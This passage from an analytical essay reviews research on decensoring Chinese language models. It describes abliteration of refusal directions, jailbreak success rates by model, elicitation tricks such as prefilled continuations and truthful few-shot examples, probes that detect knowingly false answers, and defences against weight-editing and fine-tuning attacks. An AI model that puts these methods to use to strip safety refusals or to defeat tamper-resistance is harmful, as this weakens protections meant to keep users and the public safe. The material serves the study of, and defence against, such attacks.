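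Separation here means the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The gap had shrunk to 0.53 of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30, which implies that separation fell to about 0.41 of its original value (0.53/1.30). This is close to the measured 0.38, and the two needn't match exactly because all of these figures are medians. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction at this same position in most models. Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to unintentionally weaken something close to what abliteration removes.

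All three studies concerned safety refusals. Businesses that adapt a Chinese model to their own needs might weaken its political refusals in the same way, but none of these researchers checked. In the one comparable case, Perplexity's Qwen-based decision model still had a bias about China after Perplexity adapted it.

### Strict models that are easy to get round

People may not need to alter a model if ordinary prompts can get past its refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four American, four Chinese and two small open-weight models. Its main experiment used 216 requests from an "ordinary citizen" for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, on 18 topics such as the minimum wage and online speech.

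Half the requests had high collective-action potential, meaning they asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or strike. The other half asked for help with something the citizen would write alone. Within each half, some requests supported the government's policy and some opposed it. Every request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities, a foreign democracy or invented towns. Only the names of the places and the government changed.

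| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Refused, fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The potential for collective action affected refusals more than political slant did. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to write alone, a difference of 27 points. Opposing the government raised refusals by 15 points. The models still refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for the government. Organising something apolitical, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 points.

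The American models also refused more often when a request was set in China or involved organising people, so neither pattern is unique to Chinese models. When the researchers asked the Chinese models in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to 18, partly because the models more often gave evasive or heavily qualified answers, which did not count as refusals.

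In a separate test, Liu and colleagues tried to get around the refusals, putting the same effort into every model. In English, they overcame 74.5% of refusals across the four Chinese models, compared with 40.7% across the American ones. The results for individual models show that a model's strictness is a poor predictor of how well its refusals withstand such attempts.

| Model | Refused when asked directly | Refusals overcome |
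|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 96.6% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 15.6% |

Claude and Qwen refused equally often, but Qwen's refusals were about eight times as likely to fail. The two columns come from different sets of prompts, which matters most for Gemini, whose refusal rate Liu and colleagues describe as relatively high on the second set. They overcame 87.5% of DeepSeek's refusals in English but only 26.6% in French. They call these results preliminary.

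If a determined user can get past most refusals, editing the weights adds less than it seems to. But the requests in this test were for help with abuses such as rigging elections and suppressing opponents. A dictator is more likely to make such requests than a dissident, and refusing them protects citizens. The result supports the view that publication changes little only if refusals to discuss Tiananmen are just as easy to get past. That seems likely for R1, given how easily Naseh and colleagues got it to answer. Liu and colleagues also used a published method for getting past refusals, so their test doesn't show how well ordinary users would do without any research.

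### What censors had already

China had controls on AI services before the work on refusal directions. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* reports that by early 2024 the internet regulator had approved 40 models and applications, 14 of them in January. ChinaTalk asked four chatbots political questions on both Hugging Face and the companies' own Chinese platforms, where the controls were stricter.

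In March 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued TC260-003, a document on the safety of generative AI. According to a summary on Lin's project page, *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, the document names more than 30 risks and gives guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history. Research on refusal directions contributed nothing to licensing, rules like these, the filters on hosted services, or the sanitised training text that *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes.

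The choice of what to censor is older still. Liu and colleagues cite 2013 research which found that censors on Chinese social media often allowed criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. The Chinese models show a similar pattern, but they also refused 42% of requests that involved only criticism of the government, so they seem less selective than the human censors were.

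This part of the argument holds only for research on refusal, because Chinese companies do use published alignment methods in post-training. Alibaba's description of Qwen2, which Lin quotes, mentions training on model answers, a reward model that scores answers, and a version of direct preference optimization. Alibaba would need methods like these to make a useful assistant even if the government made no political demands, so it would still have had its main methods if research on refusal had been withheld.

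### What the published methods added

Hartford's models show that evaders had a method before 2024, but not that it was as good as later methods. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training Liberated-Qwen, which is about the same size, took eight chips 72 hours, which would cost about $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Hartford was teaching a pretrained model to hold a conversation as well as leaving out refusals. Qi and colleagues had already removed most of a finished model's safety refusals for less money than abliteration costs. Abliteration's clearer advantage is that it keeps nearly all of the developer's post-training. It also works when a company releases only the finished model, while Hartford's method needs the pretrained one.

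A bigger change was the ability to target political refusals specifically. Hartford removed every refusal he could find, and harmless fine-tuning weakens safety refusals even when no one intends it to. García-Ferrero and colleagues removed most of their largest model's political refusals but kept its safety refusals. Their result depended on published work on finding and comparing directions.

Removing political refusals while keeping safety refusals may not be easy to repeat. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals and content-policy refusals are more similar to each other than to the directions for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. If political refusals resemble content-policy ones, their directions are also close to those of the safety refusals that people want to keep. Retraining is another way to protect safety refusals. When Qi and colleagues added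 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses given the worst harmfulness score fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Microsoft later did better with a much larger set of safety examples.

Publication also made claims about decensoring easier to check. Hartford released his filtered data and commands, so anyone could repeat the training, but his post doesn't include a measurement of how much less the model refuses. Lin published his test questions, which later teams reused. He also listed what a proper evaluation would need, including the same questions for every model in both languages, reference answers, and a way to separate refusals from misinformation. Without shared questions and methods, users would have to trust each developer's claim that a model was uncensored.

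### How quickly deccp followed

Lin's quick use of the research is the strongest sign that it influenced evaders. His write-up appeared about six weeks after Arditi and colleagues introduced the technique in a forum post in April 2024. Lin called the technique "new" and wrote that he was curious what it would do to a model with so much political training. He also credited Arditi and colleagues, which is better evidence than the timing because it shows where the method came from.

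The timing has another explanation, though. Alibaba had released Qwen2 only days earlier, and Lin was thinking of fine-tuning it, so he would probably have looked into its censorship that week anyway. Without a published refusal direction, he could have recommended Dolphin, which he also did, or fine-tuned the pretrained model himself. The research clearly affected how he removed the refusals, but users might still have had an uncensored Qwen2 without it.

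The dates also don't show how long the method would have taken to appear if Arditi and colleagues had not published. Their paper cites several earlier attempts to change refusals through a model's activations, including one that added directions to bypass them. Someone else might have found the same edit within months, but those earlier researchers had published too. Withholding one paper might have delayed deccp only a little, but if the whole field had worked in secret, Lin would have had no method or code to copy.

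## Whether ending refusals brings back accurate answers

People who decensor a model want accurate answers, but a lower refusal rate doesn't guarantee them. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, answers 30 accurately and answers 30 falsely, and abliteration then cuts its refusal rate to zero. If the 40 new answers are accurate as often as the old ones, the model gives 50 accurate answers and 50 false ones. If all 40 repeat the government's false account, it gives 30 accurate answers and 70 false ones.

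If publishing these methods helps people evade censorship, the methods should increase the number of accurate answers. If the methods mostly turn refusals into confident falsehoods, they could leave users worse off, since a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. If publication changes little, simple tricks should recover about as many accurate answers as methods based on research into refusal. Pan and Xu measured refusals and accuracy separately, but only in models that nobody had decensored.

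### A test built around false answers

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of methods. It studies the general problem of how to elicit true information that a model has but doesn't state, using Chinese models as a natural example.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tibet, Xinjiang and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 gave each response 0 points if it was false, 50 if it was a refusal and 100 if it was accurate. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, then used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them.

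To get reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and broke the answers into individual claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This left over 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. For a question about why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto calling for democratic freedoms.

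The researchers tested each method on Qwen3-32B and on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that can also read images, and collected ten answers to every question. Gemini 3 Flash classified each answer as a refusal or not. For answers that weren't refusals, it rated overall honesty and marked each reference fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. The researchers also pooled the ten answers and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. For example, if three answers state that Liu helped draft Charter 08, one denies it and six leave it out, the fact counts as recovered. The pooled figure is useful to an investigator who can ask a question repeatedly, and the figures for single answers are more relevant to someone who asks once.

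Some of the "facts" are closer to opinions. One states that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 police operation at a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". A model could contradict that without lying. Most of the researchers' examples are more concrete, such as the year Falun Gong's founder left China.

### Abliteration and its alternatives

For abliteration, Casademunt and colleagues used ready-made abliterated models from Hugging Face. The maker had removed a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, then trained the models a little more to repair the damage. For steering, the researchers used an honesty direction instead of a refusal direction. They computed it from pairs of identical statements, one preceded by an instruction to be accurate and the other by an instruction to give false information.

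Three other methods changed only the text given to the model. The first was a system prompt that asked the model to be honest or to be as neutral as an encyclopedia. The second placed 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs on unrelated subjects before the question. The third replaced the usual chat format with an unfinished document for the model to continue. In the document, a censored Chinese AI has dodged the question and an unbiased AI is about to answer it.

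The last method was honesty fine-tuning, which trains a model to be truthful about subjects unrelated to China. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-32B and the second is for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Answers refused | Answers with a false claim | Facts recovered over ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% / 17.6% | 36.6% / 45.4% | 68.8% / 26.5% |
| Abliteration | 0.8% / 0.6% | 23.4% / 57.8% | 85.7% / 42.5% |
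| Steering towards honesty | 2.2% / 9.7% | 24.8% / 46.4% | 84.9% / 39.5% |
| System prompt | 4.9% / 35.4% | 35.2% / 36.2% | 76.1% / 26.9% |
| 16 truthful examples | 4.6% / 13.1% | 20.7% / 48.4% | 85.9% / 49.7% |
| Unfinished document | 5.2% / 5.1% | 16.9% / 29.4% | 85.1% / 60.9% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 4.1% / 0.9% | 32.9% / 37.0% | 77.3% / 73.2% |

Abliteration made Qwen3-32B more accurate as well as more willing to answer. The share of facts in a single answer rose from 44.9% to 61.2%. The original model refused only 6.4% of the time, so turning every refusal into a perfect answer would have raised the share to only 51.3%. Abliteration must therefore have improved answers that the model was already giving. Perhaps the refusal direction also makes a model evasive when it does answer, or perhaps the repair training contributed, since the researchers found that fine-tuning on the Alpaca data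 alone could make these models more truthful.

In the smaller model, abliteration nearly eliminated refusals, but the share of all responses containing a false claim rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. Among responses that weren't refusals, the share was about 55% before (45.4/82.4) and 58% after (57.8/99.4), so the model gave more answers, and they were roughly as unreliable as before. A user who asked once would have been more likely to get a false claim after abliteration, although a user who asked ten times would have recovered more facts.

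The choice of questions puts abliteration at a disadvantage. A question that Qwen3-32B refused all five times had an average score of 50, while one that it answered falsely four times and accurately once averaged 20 and was much more likely to be selected. The test therefore contains few of the refusals that abliteration is meant to remove. Casademunt and colleagues expect that abliteration would "easily dominate" a test made of questions the model always refuses.

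The idea that ending refusals brings back accurate answers is plausible but untested. Leonard Lin's abliterated Qwen2 gives reason for doubt, because it repeated the official line on Xinjiang. A developer may train a model both to refuse a question and to give the official answer, in which case removing the refusal exposes the official answer.

The results also somewhat support the view that publication changes little. In the larger model, the 16 examples and the unfinished document recovered as many facts as abliteration did, and in the smaller one they recovered more. Neither method requires access to the weights. Much of the benefit of the examples seems to come from the long conversation before the question, since unrelated chat also helped. These methods are published too, but a user could discover the examples method by chance without knowing anything about refusal directions.

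Both methods also worked on much larger models. With the 16 examples, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered 92.0% of the facts, up from 26.1%, and the share of its answers with a false claim fell from 37.6% to 13.1%. The unfinished document lowered that share to 5.6%, close to the 3.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the facts. With the unfinished document, 13.8% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B still contained false claims.

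No method eliminated false answers in any of the models. A low rate of false claims can also be misleading if the texts leave out most of the facts. In one variant, the researchers wrote the start of the user's next message and let the smaller model continue it. Only 14.9% of the resulting texts contained a false claim, but on average they mentioned 8.6% of the facts.

### What the models already know

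The honesty fine-tuning used up to 5,000 conversations in which the user asks the assistant whether its previous response was fully honest and unbiased, and the model learns to answer truthfully. The researchers also tried a similar dataset in which the assistant plays a mechanic told to dismiss brake faults, then admits it.

None of this data concerned the censored subjects, yet the share of facts the smaller model recovered rose from 26.5% to 73.2%. The training could not have taught the model when Falun Gong's founder left China or who drafted Charter 08. Qwen3-32B wrote the training answers, so the model couldn't have picked up the facts from an American model either. It must have learned them earlier, and the new training made it more likely to state them.

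Guessing is unlikely to explain a rise of 47 points, though a model might guess a few of the vaguer facts. After the training, the model still contradicted 20.2% of the facts more often than it stated them, and never mentioned another 6.6%. It may lack those facts, or it may still be suppressing them.

The same training helped Qwen3-32B much less, and abliteration worked better on that model. The source of the training answers may also matter, even on harmless subjects. Training on Alpaca's original answers, which came from a Western model, made the Qwen models more truthful, but training on DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the same questions did not. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers may have pushed the models towards non-Chinese values.

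The researchers found further evidence of hidden knowledge by asking the models to check answers. When they showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and 8.3% of the truthful ones. The smaller model flagged 95.5% and 29.0%. But when they asked the smaller model directly whether its last response was inaccurate or biased, it flagged only 20.5% of the untruthful answers and 51.6% of the truthful ones. A user who doubts an answer would do better to paste it into a new conversation than to ask the model whether its last response was accurate.

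### A feature that affects refusals and official answers

Abliteration removes a direction associated with refusing. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a direction more closely associated with the Chinese government's position. They compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, looking for directions in one model that had no counterpart in the other.

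Their tool, a crosscoder, learns a dictionary of features from the activations of both models as they read the same text. A feature is a direction in each model's activations that tends to correspond to a recognisable subject or behaviour. The crosscoder approximates each activation h as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature in that model and f₁ is how strongly the text activates it. For any piece of text, most f values are zero.

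Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that both models share, because a shared feature helps approximate both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model. If a sentence activates a shared feature for history with strength 2 and a feature reserved for Qwen with strength 3, the crosscoder approximates Qwen's activation as 2d₁ + 3d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are Qwen's vectors for the two features. For Llama it can use only the shared feature, with Llama's own version of d₁, so the reserved feature can capture something found only in Qwen.

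Claude Opus 4.1 picked out 251 of the 6,553 features reserved for Qwen that looked worth examining. One responded to text about dissent, human rights and religious persecution in China. The researchers then steered the model with this feature, as others had done with the refusal direction.

Without steering, Qwen3-8B refused to explain the significance of 4 June 1989. With the feature turned down, it described largely peaceful protests and the army's use of force. With the feature turned up, it said the government's actions were "aimed at maintaining social stability and national unity". Steering also changed answers that were not refusals. When asked about democracy in Hong Kong, the model without steering praised the "one country, two systems" policy. With the feature turned down slightly, it added that the 2021 electoral changes had restricted who could stand for office.

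The Hong Kong answer is important for decensoring because the model had not refused the question to begin with. The feature seems to influence both whether the model answers and whose account it gives. It was also fairly easy to find, appearing in all five dictionaries the researchers trained with reserved features. Narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three of the five, and turning them down had no clear effect.

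The evidence about accuracy is limited, however. Claude Opus 4.1 rated answers to 30 questions from 1, for open discussion, to 5, for obvious propaganda, and a smooth refusal scored 3. A model could therefore improve its average score just by refusing less. Jiralerspong and Bricken had the judge rate factual accuracy for a similar feature in Llama, which made the model assert American superiority, but not for the Chinese feature. Even with the Chinese feature turned down, Qwen's answer about 1989 mentioned only "reports of human rights abuses and civilian casualties", which is vaguer than the historical record.

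The researchers found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model by comparing it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But DeepSeek made that model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so it is a weak test of whether the feature exists in models from other Chinese companies. The researchers do not say whether the feature came from deliberate training or from the text in the models' training data.

### Official accounts without refusals

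*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) compares original and abliterated versions of the same models. When the original Qwen did answer questions about Tiananmen, it wrote that "a political turmoil occurred in Beijing", and in one sample it credited the government with preserving social order. Abliteration ended the refusals but did not change this vocabulary.

Searching for official terms would be a poor way to detect the problem. Another model in the comparison, Bolt, also used terms such as "counter-revolutionary riot", but always attributed them to the government or to hardliners. Using such a term as a plain description adopts the government's position, but attributing it only tells the reader what that position is.

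Abliteration also left some evasions in place. When asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwanese independence, Bolt replied in 8 of 12 cases with just one sentence saying that researchers at Nvidia had trained it, and the abliterated version did the same. Neither version gave this reply in English. A test that checks only for apologies and phrases such as "I cannot" would count these replies as answers.

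This problem may be growing as developers release new models. Yang and colleagues found that Alibaba's image-reading models shifted from refusals to state-aligned answers, and the table gives the figures.

| Model | Refused | Advanced the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

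Ending every refusal in Qwen3.5-9B would change fewer than one answer in 20, and about a third of answers would still advance the government's account. In the oldest model, refusals were the bigger problem. Four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically. Four results can be ordered in 24 ways, two of which rise or fall perfectly, so even a perfect pattern would arise by chance 8.3% of the time (2/24).

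State-aligned answers most often replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one. Models described tanks on an avenue in Beijing as a military parade and a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. A keyword search that caught 73% of explicit refusals caught only 4.6% of state-aligned answers. Three automatic checks on wording and length, used together, still missed 83.5% of these answers.

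The language and format of a prompt also make a large difference. In the same study, 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts advanced the government's account, compared with 5.9% for English prompts. The rate was 36.5% when the researchers named a subject in text and 9.8% when they showed the model a picture of it, perhaps because the model often didn't recognise the picture. A decensored model that does well with English questions or photographs could therefore still do badly with questions typed in Chinese.

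Identifying state-aligned answers takes some judgement. Three human experts agreed closely about refusals, but much less about whether an answer advanced the official account. By the experts' majority view, 86% of the answers that the main AI judge flagged were state-aligned, but the judge caught only 44% of all state-aligned answers. On those figures, the true rate would be about twice the measured one (0.86/0.44 ≈ 1.95), though this correction is rough because it rests on a sample of 200 answers.

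### Detecting false answers inside the model

If a model represents a statement as false while making it, this might be detectable from its activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from conversations in which the assistant knowingly said something false and conversations in which it did not. In most of the false examples, the assistant contradicted a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. The researchers then applied the probes to political answers without further training.

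They reused the 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues and tested five Qwen3.5 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3. After each answer, they asked whether it was truthful and filled in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The difference between the probe's scores for the two replies measured how strongly the probe indicated a lie.

In every model with at least 9 billion parameters, all four kinds of probe had at least a 98% chance of scoring a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen honest one. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the chance was 61% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. One kind of probe, using a cut-off set in advance on other conversations, caught at least 86% of the false answers from the larger Qwen models and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the honest ones.

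These figures apply only to clear-cut cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its confidence that each answer contained a falsehood from 0 to 100, and the researchers used only answers rated above 90 or below 10. This left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers, probably including many that mixed accurate facts with the official line. The honest answers came from only 2 of the 90 questions for one model and no more than 22 for any model, so the probes might partly have been responding to differences in topic.

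The probes also aren't designed to catch every state-aligned answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues set out to detect statements that a model believes are false, excluding misleading but true ones. A model could accurately describe China's economic growth in the 1980s and leave out the protests without triggering a probe. Even when a probe works, it can flag an answer but can't supply the missing facts.

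Probes might be more useful for distinguishing suppression from ignorance. Pan and Xu could not tell whether the model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist was suppressing the correct answer or had never learned it. A probe should respond more strongly if the model has learned the correct answer. Nobody has tested this on invented answers of that kind, but doing so would help distinguish false answers that fine-tuning on unrelated data could correct from those that need new information.

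### What a sound test must measure

For each question, a test of decensoring should record whether the model refused and which reference facts it stated, contradicted or left out. It should also judge framing separately, since a model can get the facts right and still present one government's view as settled. Human experts should check a sample of those judgements. The companies that sell decensored Qwen models mostly combine several of these failures into one percentage, which makes their figures hard to interpret.

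Testers should draw questions from a list that has not been filtered by how the model answers. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that produced falsehoods, and Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 censored. An unfiltered list would include questions the model always refuses, those it answers falsely and those it already answers well, in the proportions that users would encounter. Testers should ask each question in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese, and compare the altered model with the original. They should also test a copy fine-tuned on unrelated material, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat can improve accuracy by itself.

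The most informative experiment would use questions that one model always refuses. Researchers could abliterate the model using a direction computed from political prompts, apply honesty fine-tuning to a second copy, and give the unaltered model 16 truthful examples. They would then count the accurate facts and false claims in individual answers. If abliteration recovered far more facts than the examples did, without adding many false claims, evaders would be gaining something from published research on refusal that they could not easily get otherwise. If the examples worked equally well, the research would matter much less for accuracy. If the abliterated model mostly repeated the official account, ending its refusals would have made the censorship harder to notice. Casademunt and colleagues have released their code and prompts, so the main task would be choosing new questions.

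## Whether developers can make censorship hard to remove

The Chinese companies whose models people have decensored seem to have made little effort to prevent it. They can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but they could build defences into future models. If those defences worked, people who remove censorship might lose their advantage within one or two model generations.

Safety researchers have tried for years to make safety training hard to undo, so that open-weight models keep refusing to help with weapons or crime. They tested their defences on harmful requests, biology and medicine, so how well these would protect political censorship is partly guesswork.

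### Spreading or hiding the refusal signal

Abliteration works because refused and answered requests differ along a direction that is easy to find. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest that the direction is easy to find because most refusals are short and nearly identical. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, each of which gave a neutral overview of the topic, refused the request and explained why it was unethical.

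They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers, hoping to spread the refusal signal over many directions. They then abliterated both the original and fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused before and after abliteration.

| Model | Original refusals | Longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
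| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The fine-tuning lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then lowered the fine-tuned Llama 2's score by another 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for the original model.

A censor couldn't copy this method unchanged, because a refusal that opens with a neutral overview of the Tiananmen protests reveals what the censor wants to hide. The overview could present the official account instead, but that would amount to training the model to give state-aligned answers. The tests also covered only the removal of a single direction, in models with at most 7 billion parameters.

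Later defences are designed to make the refusal direction harder to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, a method that replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to read them. AMRA raised the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points for Gemma-2-9B.

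Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. They measure how far apart the two groups are with

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 and leaves the variances at 1, d falls to 0.16/2 = 0.08. The model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations. Halving them all in the first example would put the averages 2 apart and reduce each variance to 0.25, so d would still be 4/0.5 = 8.

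At each step, the method selects prompts that are still easy to separate, recomputes the direction and reduces d. It also trains the model to keep giving its original refusals and answers. The model must therefore still distinguish the two kinds of request, but in a way that removing the direction does not disrupt.

INSEP also trains the model to refuse when its reply already begins with a compliant phrase. A developer that adapted this training to political questions might block the prefilling that got R1 to discuss censored subjects.

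Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four of which edit the weights to remove refusals. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and the overall score also covers answer quality, unnecessary refusals and general knowledge.

| Defence | Harm after abliteration | Harm, worst of five attacks | Answers that address the question | Overall score |
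|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 98.7% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99.5% | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 96.6% | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.12 | 52.7% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 0.29 |

AMRA's low harm scores are misleading because nearly half of the model's answers no longer addressed the question. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one of the eight models.

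INSEP had the highest average score on all eight, but its inventors ran the comparison, and most of the attack prompts overlapped with its training prompts. They did not test it against fine-tuning or against attackers who search for a new direction in the defended model. They say it makes attacks harder but not impossible.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) appeared too late for their comparison. Brugere and colleagues describe a method that adds a strong false signal as a decoy, so that an attacker removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. A developer can apply the method to a finished model without more fine-tuning.

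None of these defences would stop every kind of decensoring. For instance, Casademunt and colleagues used truthful examples and honesty fine-tuning, which don't rely on a refusal direction.

### Safeguards against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change almost any behaviour, including state-aligned answers, so it threatens censorship more broadly than abliteration does. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known early attempt to resist fine-tuning.

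The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training then repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, checks how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights so that it will survive better next time. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

a · L(attack(θ)) + b · K(θ)

L measures how badly the safeguard fails after the simulated attack, and K measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost. The constants a and b set the balance between the two.

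How well TAR resisted attack depended heavily on the choice of L. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction errors, the errors rose only in the first few steps of an attack, and then the attacker recovered. Training the model to keep its predictions as uncertain as possible held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

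Later tests were much less encouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. They tried many settings for each attack and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1.

The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without TAR, but the TAR model was far less capable. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that 0.27 drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly reduced average harmfulness in one and had no effect on the other two.

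Some defences helped against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A similar defence might stop a business from accidentally weakening a model's political refusals while adapting the model to its needs.

Training a model to resist fine-tuning probably wouldn't stop a company that set out to decensor it. Perplexity trained R1 1776 on 40,000 prompts, which would take 2,500 steps at 16 prompts per step. A defence that reduces a model's ability as much as TAR does would also be hard to justify for a company that releases its models to attract users.

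### Keeping facts out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't reveal information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. In a later stage of training, another version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

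The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) from papers on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main safeguard used for comparison.

More precise filtering may work better still. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The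 effect grew with model size, and the models people usually want to decensor are much larger than the models tested.

The filtered models often produced made-up medical answers, such as "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer might prefer a refusal, and filtered models can still be trained to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one that had never seen the medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model. A censor could therefore filter a topic out of the training data and also train the model to reliably refuse questions about it.

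In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training a model to be worse at the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to predict some of those documents less accurately. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

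That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is very roughly 20 books, or only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The test also measures how well the model predicts medical text, so an attacker who matches the unfiltered model has not necessarily restored all of its medical knowledge.

Filtering would probably protect political censorship less well than these results suggest. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is getting good training data, since one collection of weapons-related material and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But encyclopedias, newspapers and human rights reports already cover the Tiananmen killings in detail, and anyone outside China can collect these sources cheaply.

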